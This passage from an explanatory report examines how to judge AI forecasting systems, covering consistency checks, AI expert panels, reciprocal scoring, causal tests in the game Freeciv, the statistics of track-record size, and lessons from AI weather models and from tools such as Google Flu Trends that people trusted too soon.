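| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive correlation means that forecasters who contradicted themselves more also had worse Brier scores. Consistency on the conditional rule predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, and so did consistency on a longer version with three events. Consistency on the negation rule did not predict accuracy on the news questions, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate.

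The combined result is less impressive because better models tend to be better at everything. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam, which doesn't test forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so checking all ten rules predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did. The conditional rule predicted accuracy much better than the exam did, but on a small group of models that are now two years old.

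A forecaster can also satisfy some rules without knowing anything. One who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten, including negation and conjunction, but fails the conditional rule because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. This may partly explain why that rule was more informative.

A failed check proves that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but not which one. Passing does not show that the forecasts are accurate. Forecasters 2 and 3 in the example both obey every rule but describe very different futures. If regulators approve no new drug and resistance rises, Forecaster 2 gets Brier scores of 0.16 on A and 0.07 on B, while Forecaster 3 gets 0.81 and 0.59. Checking for contradictions could not have revealed this difference in advance.

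Removing the contradictions doesn't reliably help either. Paleka and colleagues built a system that replaces a model's forecasts with the bettor's corrected prices. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but not reliably on other rules, and their accuracy didn't reliably improve. In the example, the correction improves the combined score of the two forecasts about approval whatever the outcome, by an amount equal to the bettor's guaranteed profit. But it lowers the forecast for A from 40% to 34.8%, which makes that forecast worse if regulators do approve the drug. FutureSearch's product already reconciles its answers to related questions, so a low rate of contradictions is weak evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

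Researchers don't yet know whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years. To allow a test of this, Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028, arranged them into 3,000 consistency checks and recorded GPT-4o's results. Once the questions resolve, researchers can check whether the model's contradictions in 2024 were a sign of inaccurate forecasts.

### Agreement with experts

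Many official risk estimates come from panels of experts. In the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, experts independently write down their estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts and the facilitator with language models. They gave five copies of a model different roles, such as an Antarctic geophysicist and a specialist in past climates, and had a model write the summaries. One study of melting ice sheets, run with GPT-5.1, took 24 minutes and cost $17.

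Lorenz and Fritz say that a reliable panel must be accurate on similar quantities with known answers, and that its estimates must respond to relevant evidence. They treat agreement with human experts as supporting evidence rather than a requirement, because experts can be wrong.

To test the panel against known answers, the researchers used three collections of computer-security tasks. The panel saw how often various AI agents had succeeded and had to estimate the success rate of one more. GPT-5.1 was off by about 5 percentage points on average. Using the other agents' average as the estimate gave an error of 12 to 20 points. The estimates did depend on what the panel knew. When the researchers hid the names and descriptions of the agents and tasks, the correlation between estimates and results on two of the collections fell from above 0.9 to below zero.

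An estimate can still change by the wrong amount in response to evidence. Lorenz and Fritz gave the ice-sheet panel a few years of newer measurements, which were close to the earlier trend. The panel's median estimate for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the 20% fall is the right response, and nobody can check whether it is.

They then repeated three studies that human experts had already done. In the first, experts estimated how likely someone was to develop working malware with help from AI. How closely GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts depended on the panel. Its estimates differed from one human panel's by an average of 5 points, but a second human panel differed from the first by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from the second by at least 11.6.

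In the second study, about ransomware, most of the AI panellists misunderstood a question. A briefing sheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment among them is $550,000. The human experts correctly estimated the amount per paying victim, but most of the AI panellists multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. One copy of Claude Opus 4.1 read the question correctly and answered $575,000. After seeing a summary of the other answers, it treated its answer as an outlier and cut it to $275,000. Discussion had increased agreement among the panel but eliminated the correct reading. Comparison with the human estimates revealed the problem, and rewording the question fixed it. A panel on a new subject would have no human estimates to reveal such a mistake.

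In the third study, experts had estimated how much the ice sheets would raise the sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the models' estimates were close to the experts' medians for near dates and diverged from them for distant ones. But for 2050, the nearest date, the estimates were close only under mild warming. Under high warming, both models gave about 65 millimetres, while the experts gave 120. For 2300 under high warming, GPT-5.1's estimate was still about half the experts' figure, Opus 4.1's had caught up with the experts' figure, and the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

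This study came out in 2019, years before the models' training ended, so it could have been in both models' training data. A model could have memorised what the experts predicted for 2300, even though, as Lorenz and Fritz point out, nobody could have memorised the actual sea level. The large differences suggest that the models didn't simply copy the experts. A close match would have been harder to interpret. If an AI panel forecast 1.9 million attributable deaths from drug resistance in 2050, for example, it might only be repeating the forecast in *The Lancet*.

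Models and experts can make the same mistake even without copying. An AI panel that agreed with the International Energy Agency's underestimates of solar power would also have been wrong, and one that disagreed might have looked unreliable. The models' 65 millimetres could likewise prove more accurate than the experts' 120. A large disagreement is a good reason to read both sides' arguments, but it doesn't prove that either side is wrong.

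The five roles add less variety than five people would. In the ransomware study, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after discussion, while the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after discussion. Someone who wants a second opinion should therefore ask a different company's model. They should also look at the spread of first-round answers, since the final spread understates the panel's uncertainty.

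### Predicting other forecasters

People work harder on a forecast if they expect a reward for accuracy, but nobody can pay out that reward on a question about 2100. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed instead dividing skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. As Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is everyone's natural choice.

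The method can also reward less careful answers. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once all three settle on one of these numbers, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, they have to do it too to win. The method therefore depends on including some forecasters whom the others trust to work hard.

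In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the effect of offering people money for matching a panel of superforecasters. The questions resolved at the end of that month and covered matters such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win money for accuracy, another for matching the panel, and the third through a lottery unrelated to their forecasts. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. When the researchers scored whole ranges instead of central estimates, the group rewarded for matching did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy. This is good evidence that a reward for matching superforecasters makes people try harder, at least on questions that resolve in less than a month.

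A second study shows that agreement between forecasters does not prove they are accurate. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths with and without 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies in a very similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, and deaths that year had passed 300,000 by the end of September. Their ranges did include the 2020 figure. Later research supported parts of their ranking but gave only weak support to their top single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

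Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that forecasters share. Suppose two forecasts of the world's electricity use in 2050 are both 1,000 TWh too low for the same reason, and each also has an independent error of typically 50 TWh. The shared error cancels when one forecast is subtracted from the other, so the forecasts typically differ by √(50² + 50²), or about 71 TWh. Both forecasters would get excellent reciprocal scores even though their forecasts were about 1,000 TWh too low.

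This danger is greater for AI forecasters because they have learned from much of the same text, and copies of one model share nearly everything. The reward can also discourage a forecaster from using unusual information. Someone who finds an important hospital report in a rare language would earn a higher reward by ignoring it if the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Fifty copies of one model don't have independent chances, because a search that fails for one will probably fail for the rest.

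*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict another team's forecasts, for long-range scenarios and for judging how insightful an explanation is. A good score is evidence that a forecaster understands what skilled people currently believe. A bad score could come from careless work or from noticing something everyone else has missed. Using human superforecasters as the other team would at least stop AI systems from earning high scores just by resembling one another.

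### Conditional and causal questions

Governments mostly want to know what a policy would change, and a conditional forecast can mislead them about that, as in the example of a pause in AI training. The conditional probability of an outcome Y given a policy X is P(Y | X). The causal probability, P(Y | do(X)), is the probability of Y if somebody imposes X from outside.

The COVID-19 study tried to get causal answers by telling participants to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately and that nothing else changed. This removes the question of why the government acted, but the answers still can't be scored because only one course of events happens.

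Ordinary conditional forecasts are easier to test. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on them, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the systems in that test seemed not to fully understand the concept. The institute's experts told the blog's author, Scott Alexander, that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. They wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person, but they expected a new experiment to give a clearer answer within months.

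Astral Codex Ten reports Cassi's confidence in its own conditional forecasts without giving any scores. That confidence may be justified, since AI has improved a lot in a year. Cassi could support it by publishing a batch of conditional forecasts in advance, scoring the ones whose conditions come true, and comparing those scores with the scores of its unconditional forecasts for the same events. If the conditional forecasts did no better, the system would have gained nothing from considering the condition. Outsiders could also apply the conditional rule to the whole batch on the day of publication.

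### Replaying a game with one change

Testing causal forecasts requires a world that can be run twice, such as a computer game. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a test that uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which several civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. A forecaster gets a report on a game after 60 turns, with tables, maps and a list of events. In one game, a civilisation called Komi has 19 cities, and the forecaster might have to estimate the chance that it will have more than 25 at turn 240. The computer then continues the game and scores the estimate.

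The published test has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones from 11 games. Nine leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, could read the reports almost perfectly, so misreading doesn't explain their errors. Their average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the models' averages at 150 and 210 turns. On numerical questions, their errors were 4.8 times as large at 210 turns as at 30. If the quantities followed a random walk, the errors would be only about 2.6 times as large (√7).

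Skill at forecasting the game has some connection with skill at forecasting real events. Across 30 models, rankings for events 30 turns ahead correlated at 0.63 with rankings on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation fell to 0.17 at 150 turns, which could be chance, but was 0.48 at 210 turns. Lee and colleagues also tested ten people on the game, and their combined forecast did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. That group is too small to show whether good human forecasters would beat the models.

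To create a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game at turn 60, change one thing and let the computer play on. In two pilot tests, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. They then compared each model's forecasts with and without information about the change. The information moved all nine models' forecasts slightly closer to the outcome on average in both pilots.

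In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the original questions, 0.165 when the question included an "if" that changed nothing, and 0.360 when the "if" was a real switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if". But 0.360 is much worse than always saying 50%. The model may have misjudged what a republic does, or the altered games may have been harder to predict.

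These demonstrations are too small to settle how good AI is at causal forecasting. The researchers haven't yet released the part with ordinary conditional questions, so the game can't yet show whether AI handles them worse than unconditional ones. They also want to replay each position many times with different random events. If Komi passed 25 cities in 620 of 1,000 replays, the right forecast would be about 62%, and they could score forecasts against that number instead of a single yes-or-no outcome.

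A companion study, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), found that the models badly underestimated how often a civilisation's treasury would collapse in the game. They gave each treasury a 10% chance of ending up below a certain level, but in forecasts 180 to 210 turns ahead, this happened about half the time. This weakness matters for global risks because people asking about disasters most need to know about collapses.

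Alexander suggests that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in Freeciv and in reality, even though reality is harder. That is plausible, but Freeciv has fixed rules and opponents that follow a program, whereas doctors, governments and bacteria adapt. Lee and colleagues suggest adding simulated epidemics, which would be closer to antimicrobial resistance. But the designers would have to decide how quickly resistance spreads and how hospitals respond, and nobody knows either for 2050, so an AI forecaster could predict the simulation very well and still be wrong about real hospitals.

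## How large a track record would be enough

A forecaster that never contradicts itself and agrees with the experts can still be wrong, and the only way to find out is to compare its forecasts with what happened. A few hundred independent questions are enough to detect a large advantage over a baseline, but detecting a small one takes thousands. For worldwide catastrophes, no track record of realistic length can distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one.

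### Telling skill from luck

Suppose two forecasters give the same event chances of 60% and 75%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.0625, so the second leads by 0.0975. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.5625, and the first leads by 0.2025. On a single question, luck matters far more than any likely difference in skill. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, show that the lead has a standard deviation of

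2 × (difference between the two forecasts) × √(*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *q* is the event's true chance. With forecasts 15 points apart and a true chance of 50%, this is 0.15.

Over *n* independent questions, luck typically moves the average lead by 0.15 ÷ √*n*. Researchers usually ask for a lead of at least 1.96 times this amount, because two equally good forecasters would end up that far apart only 5% of the time. A true lead of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, since luck is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. For an 80% chance of passing, the true lead must be larger by another 0.84 times the same amount. The two multiples add up to 2.8, so

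*n* = (2.8 × 0.15 ÷ true lead)².

Detecting a true lead of 0.01 therefore takes about 1,760 questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov get 1,392 because they test only whether a forecaster beats the market, not whether it does worse.

A lead of 0.01 in average score is worth having, since MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates that someone whose probabilities are always ten percentage points off scores only 0.01 worse on average than someone who knows the true chances. On evenly balanced questions, the worse forecaster has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400. MacKay once won his mathematics department's World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002 over 64 matches. By his rule of thumb, a winner needs a margin of about 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

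AI forecasting contests are small by this standard. Bots and professionals had 99 questions in common in Metaculus's spring contest, so reaching 1,760 would take 18 contests of that size. Confirming Cassi's 0.0047 lead over the superforecasters on ForecastBench would take about 8,000 questions, even if both had answered the same ones. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also simulated three forecasters that had information the market lacked. After 350 forecasts each, all three were ahead of the market, but none by a significant margin.

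### Questions that share a cause

These numbers hold only if each question adds independent evidence. Questions about drug resistance in 20 neighbouring countries don't, because one new strain could raise resistance in all of them. A forecaster who happened to expect that strain would get credit 20 times for one good guess.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

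where *m* is the number of questions in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between a forecaster's leads on two questions in the same group. Each question counts once for its own luck, plus *ρ* for the luck it shares with each of the others. For groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. A record of 1,000 such questions carries as much information as 1,000 ÷ 4.8, or about 208, independent ones.

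| True lead in Brier score | Independent questions needed | Questions needed in groups of 20 (correlation 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70 | 340 |
| 0.02 | 440 | 2,100 |
| 0.01 | 1,760 | 8,500 |
| 0.005 | 7,060 | 33,900 |

Asking more questions about the same groups soon adds little information. The 1,000 questions form 50 groups, and even an unlimited number of questions about those 50 would be worth only 50 ÷ 0.2 = 250 independent ones. Spreading the same 1,000 questions over 100 groups of ten would be worth 357 independent questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) raises the same issue about tests of AI programming skill, one of which takes all its tasks from 12 software projects.

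Correcting for correlation between questions can greatly reduce the effective size of a test. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation of about 0.9 between them. The resulting design effect of 40 makes the test equivalent to about 130 independent questions and increases the margin of error on a model's accuracy from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines nine pairs of neighbouring models in a ranking based on 12,032 exam questions. The test can't separate four of the pairs if all the questions are treated as independent, or six if questions on the same subject are treated as correlated.

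Correlated outcomes would also weaken a track record on the question about *E. coli* resistance in Europe. If an examiner turns it into a yes-or-no question for each of 30 countries every year, and the correlation between countries is 0.2, the design effect is 6.8. A year of results is then equivalent to about 4.4 independent questions, and five years to about 22. Five years of results would be enough to detect only a very large lead over the baseline, of about 0.09.

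When questions share a cause, contests also reward gambling, such as treating one election result as certain. Among many contestants, the winner is likely to be someone whose gamble succeeded. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each forecast.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of some worldwide catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. Thirty years then pass without such a catastrophe. The chance of this is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, if the first forecaster is right, and 0.999³⁰, or 97%, if the second is. Thirty quiet years therefore favour the second forecaster by only about 1.3 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should now give the second a 57% chance of being right. It would take about 330 quiet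 years to reach odds of 20 to 1.

Smaller disasters provide evidence faster. Suppose the disagreement is over whether a region's yearly risk of a severe outbreak is 1% or 0.1%, and there are 30 regions whose outbreaks are independent. Ten years then provide 300 chances for an outbreak. The probability of at least two outbreaks is 80% if the yearly risk is 1%, but under 4% if it is 0.1%, so two or more would be strong evidence for the higher risk. However, microbes cross borders, so 30 real regions would provide less evidence than 30 independent ones. Applying the result to worldwide outbreaks would also require an argument that they follow the same pattern as regional ones.

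The choice of score matters as well. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts have more negative scores. (Metaculus compares its bots with professionals by the difference between their logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100.) If the true risk is 1% a year, the two forecasters can expect these scores:

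| Forecast | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score | Brier score in a year with a catastrophe | Logarithmic score in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00990 | −0.056 | 0.980 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.00998 | −0.070 | 0.998 | −6.9 |

If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.1% is too low by a factor of ten, but its average Brier score is less than 1% worse than that of a 1% forecast. Its average logarithmic score is 25% worse. The scores differ this much because the Brier score depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which is less than one percentage point, while the logarithmic score depends on their ratio.

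*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) considers an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. The Brier score favours a forecaster who calls the event impossible over one who says 1 in 400. Under the logarithmic score, the first forecaster would get minus infinity if the event happened. Jewson wants meteorologists to abandon the Brier score altogether.

An average score over mixed questions can also hide skill on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the events have a 50% chance and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events, but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the others, gets a better overall score of about 0.10.

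A single wrong resolution can ruin a good forecaster's logarithmic score. In one set of automatically resolved questions, 1% to 5% of the resolutions were wrong. Suppose 10,000 questions each concern an event with a true chance of 0.1%, and 1% of the resolutions are wrong. The record will contain about ten correct "yes" resolutions and 100 false ones. No score can correct for that, so someone has to check every "yes" by hand. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together.

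A better scoring rule also can't add evidence. After thirty quiet years, the lower forecast leads by 0.27 in total logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the 1.3-to-1 odds above.

### Disasters of very different sizes

Epidemics vary enormously in how many people they kill. Suppose an epidemic with at least 1,000 deaths has a 10% chance of reaching 10,000, a 1% chance of reaching 100,000, and so on. Half of these epidemics would kill fewer than 2,000 people. Epidemics with 1 million to 10 million deaths would be a thousand times rarer than those with 1,000 to 10,000, but would add as much to the average. Statisticians call such a quantity fat-tailed, because extreme values are common enough to dominate the average.

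Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo objected in 2020 to single-number forecasts of fat-tailed quantities such as pandemic deaths. In their example, someone who predicts 2,000 deaths for every epidemic will often be close, until one epidemic kills millions. No one could have foreseen this from the earlier successes. They argued that people who manage such risks should focus on how bad the extremes can get rather than on the most likely number.

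This is a strong objection to forecasts of single numbers, but people can still test forecasts of thresholds and ranges. "Will this epidemic kill more than 100,000 people?" has a yes-or-no answer, and its Brier score stays between 0 and 1 however many people die. Weather researchers already test forecasts of extremes this way. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) set one threshold at each place's historical record for the month and others increasingly far beyond it. They used the Brier score to test forecasts of whether the weather would pass each threshold. They tested forecasts of how far it would go with a version of the continuous ranked probability score that treats all values short of the threshold as the same.

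Such a test has to include days when nothing extreme happened. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that scoring only the extreme days encourages forecasters to predict extremes all the time, since nobody counts their false alarms. People who praise an expert for predicting the last pandemic make the same mistake if they don't ask how many pandemics the expert predicted that never happened.

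Threshold tests become weaker at higher levels of damage. In the example, 1,000 epidemics would include about ten with more than 100,000 deaths, one with more than a million, and probably none with more than ten million. A good record at the lowest threshold makes a forecaster more believable at the next one, but nobody can check its forecasts at the highest.

### What a trading profit shows

The Hindustan Times reported that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Because markets are hard to beat, this looks like a substitute for a track record of thousands of questions.

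The money grew about 55,000-fold. If every price on Kalshi were fair, no betting strategy would have more than a 1-in-55,000 chance of doing that. If someone had picked this developer in advance, luck would be a very poor explanation. But the developer became known because of the profit. If 55,000 people each gambled $35 as boldly as possible, one of them could be expected to end up with about as much, and that person would be the one in the news. The same caution applies to the best of ForecastBench's 527 entries. Far fewer than 55,000 people build AI forecasters, though, so an advantage of some kind seems more likely than pure luck.

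It is harder to tell what the advantage was, because the profit depends on the size and number of the bets as much as on the forecasts. Suppose a bettor wins 60% of bets that pay even money. MacKay explains the Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth by staking a fraction 2*p* − 1 of the money each time, where *p* is the chance of winning. Here that fraction is 20%, and the money typically grows by 2% per bet, so $35 becomes $1.94 million after about 540 bets. A bettor with the same forecasts who stakes 2% each time would have about $270, and one who stakes 50% would lose almost everything. The Hindustan Times also did not report whether Preseen's AI system chose the bets.

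Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who run a rival benchmark, object to profit as a measure for the same reason. They cite an experiment in which six leading AI models traded real money for 57 days. The models lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, a difference that presumably didn't come from their ability to forecast.

FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio has grown by 6% since June, from $100,000 to $106,000. If the company had placed 100 independent even-money bets of $1,000, luck alone would typically have moved the total up or down by $10,000, so a $6,000 gain would be weak evidence of skill. The company could get more evidence from the same trades by publishing each forecast with its time and the market price at that moment. Outsiders could then score the forecasts against the prices, regardless of how much was bet.

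### When the model changes

A track record applies to the whole system that produced it, including the language model, the search tools, the instructions and any final adjustment of the probabilities. Developers replace these parts every few months, so by the time a ten-year forecast resolves, the system that made it will probably have been out of use for nine years.

Zhang and Stadie warn that an old model's knowledge goes out of date and that a new model may have been trained on the answers, so neither keeping the old system nor testing the new one on old questions solves the problem.

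Some of the track record is still useful after the system is upgraded. The questions, resolution rules, baselines and outcomes stay the same. A company whose last five versions all beat the same baseline has also given some evidence that it knows how to build and check such systems.

The easiest way to extend the record to a new version is to run it alongside the old one on the same open questions for a while. Their forecasts will usually be close, so most of the luck drops out of the comparison. If they typically differ by five percentage points, the standard deviation of the lead is at most 0.05, and about 200 independent questions are enough to detect a lead of 0.01. This extends the record only at the time horizon of those questions, because a new version that does equally well over three months could still make different mistakes about 2050.

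### How weather forecasters came to trust AI

AI forecasts have come closest to earning trust in weather forecasting. The forecasters who adopted them had the great advantage of finding out within days whether a forecast was right and then being able to make another.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its AI model, AIFS, four times a day in October 2023. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that the centre published the forecasts during this trial. The centre made the model operational on 25 February 2025, after about 2,000 runs, but kept its physics-based model running too. ECMWF (2025) announced that AIFS beat leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%. A forecaster of drug resistance who gets one outcome a year for a country would need about 2,000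 years to collect as many results there.

Even so, a fault later appeared in the rain forecasts of the first operational version, and ECMWF released a new version in August 2025 to correct it. Before switching to the next major versions of both models on 12 May 2026, it ran them in parallel with the old ones and let users test the data.

Good average results also left doubts about how well AI weather models forecast extremes. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan reported in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that AIFS Single had accurately forecast a once-in-a-century snowfall on the American Gulf Coast four days ahead, but still struggled with small-scale extremes. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that three other AI models did worse than ECMWF's physics-based model on record-breaking heat,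 cold and wind. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. *Science Advances* published the study in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Co-author Sebastian Engelke said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

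Part of the difference comes from what each type of model predicts. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. Developers trained these AI models to minimise the squared error, so their best forecast is the average, 39°C, which is below the record. A physics-based simulation produces one of the two possible temperatures, so it predicts a record half the time. Forecasting the average still gives a smaller mean squared error (9 against 18).

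Zhang re-examined the question with Biegert and colleagues. The physics-based model tended to do better when they scored only record-breaking days, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. Most of the AI models' errors were missed records, and most of the physics-based model's were false alarms. Neither type of score is neutral, since scoring only record-breaking days ignores false alarms, and one of the other scores could penalise false alarms three times as heavily as misses.

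Newer AI models give a range of possible outcomes, which makes the comparison fairer. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two of them on heat in 2022, up to five days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based range, compared with 9% to 17% for the better AI model. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based rate to a similar level, but the AI models still had better overall scores for extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI did better on record heat and cold, while its advantage on wind shrank for larger records and longer horizons. They found that using a different dataset as the truth could reverse a ranking of forecasts for 2020.

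AI may therefore be better at forecasting record heat after all, though both studies tested forecasts for 2022, so the same few heatwaves may have influenced both results. Weather researchers had thousands of forecasts and good measurements, yet they still disagreed about how well the models predicted extremes, even after the models had done well on ordinary days. A good average score on slower risks, such as resistance or energy use, would be even weaker evidence that an AI forecaster could predict a sudden epidemic or an oil shock.

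### A checklist for a track record

The record should be larger when the stakes are higher. For a high-stakes decision, a user could accept only a 1% chance of mistaking luck for skill, instead of 5%, and ask for a 95% chance of detecting a real lead, instead of 80%. This raises the 2.8 in the formula to 4.2, and the number of independent questions needed to detect a lead of 0.01 from 1,760 to about 4,000. The next list gives what a user should be able to confirm before trusting a forecast at a given horizon. An AI forecaster could meet the whole list today for horizons of a few months, but none can meet the third point for 2050.

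1. The developer published every forecast before the outcome was known, including those from unsuccessful versions and accounts.
2. The questions have the same form and subject as the one the user wants to ask, and someone other than the developer chose them or fixed a rule for choosing them.
3. The forecasts resolved at the horizon the user cares about. Ten-year forecasts made in 2030 and 2031 share nine years, so they count as little more than one.
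4. The forecaster beat "no change", the current trend and any available market price or official projection, all named in advance.
5. The number of questions, divided by the design effect, is large enough for the smallest lead that would matter. For a cheap and reversible decision, that might be a lead of 0.05 and 70 independent questions.
6. The record covers several separate periods, at least one of which includes a break in the trend.
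7. For rare or extreme events, the examiner fixed the thresholds beforehand, counted false alarms as well as misses, and reported the logarithmic score next to the Brier score.
8. The version on sale made the forecasts, or it has matched the version that did on about 200 independent open questions.

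## What early use and delay each cost

No AI forecaster can meet all of that checklist for 2050, so anyone who needs a forecast now has to use an unproven tool or do without one. People who trust a tool too soon can waste money and attention, or underestimate a danger. Those who wait still have to make decisions with whatever forecast they had before. Which mistake is worse depends on how expensive it is to act, how much could be lost and how easily people can change course later.

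### Three tools that people trusted too soon

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Google compared 50 million common search queries with past figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and kept the 45 that matched best. The estimates came out one to two weeks before the CDC's figures. Early reports put their accuracy at 97%, according to *Social media*, an article on tracking outbreaks.

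The tool then missed the first American wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. Google recalibrated it, but *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* describes a second failure in the winter of 2012–13, when the estimates were far too high and put the peak three weeks late. At one point they were more than double the CDC's figures. Between August 2011 and September 2013 they were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and even three-week-old CDC data reflected current flu levels more accurately. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

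With 50 million queries and only 1,152 data points to match, some queries were bound to fit by chance. Google's engineers had to throw out searches about high-school basketball, which follow the same seasons as flu. Google also kept changing its search engine, first to suggest additional searches and later to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes may have increased flu searches even when flu itself had not increased. There is little sign of serious harm, because the CDC kept publishing its own figures and anyone could compare them with Google's estimates.

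The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) published its first COVID-19 forecast in late March 2020, predicting about 81,000 US deaths over the next four months, with a 95% range from 38,000 to 162,000. In early April it lowered the forecast to about 60,000 deaths by 4 August, with an upper limit of 127,000. The country passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April and had around 150,000 by 4 August.

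The early model assumed that daily deaths would fall about as fast as they had risen, and its ranges were much too narrow. When Roman Marchant and colleagues checked its next-day forecasts of deaths in each state, as many as 70% of the outcomes fell outside the 95% ranges, where only 5% should have. White House officials cited the model, and a low forecast in April may have made early reopening look safer, but it is very hard to show which decisions it changed. IHME later changed its methods. In an example set in December 2020, *International COVID-19 mortality forecast visualization* shows IHME's model as one of the two most accurate over longer periods in rich countries.

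The third tool is a sepsis alarm from Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals. Epic's own tests suggested that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the alarm would score the first higher 76% to 83% of the time. A coin toss would get 50%. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues reported 63%, based on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level they examined, the alarm flagged 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so doctors would have to check about eight patients to find one. The study measured missed cases and unnecessary alerts, but not whether anyone died because a doctor trusted the alarm.

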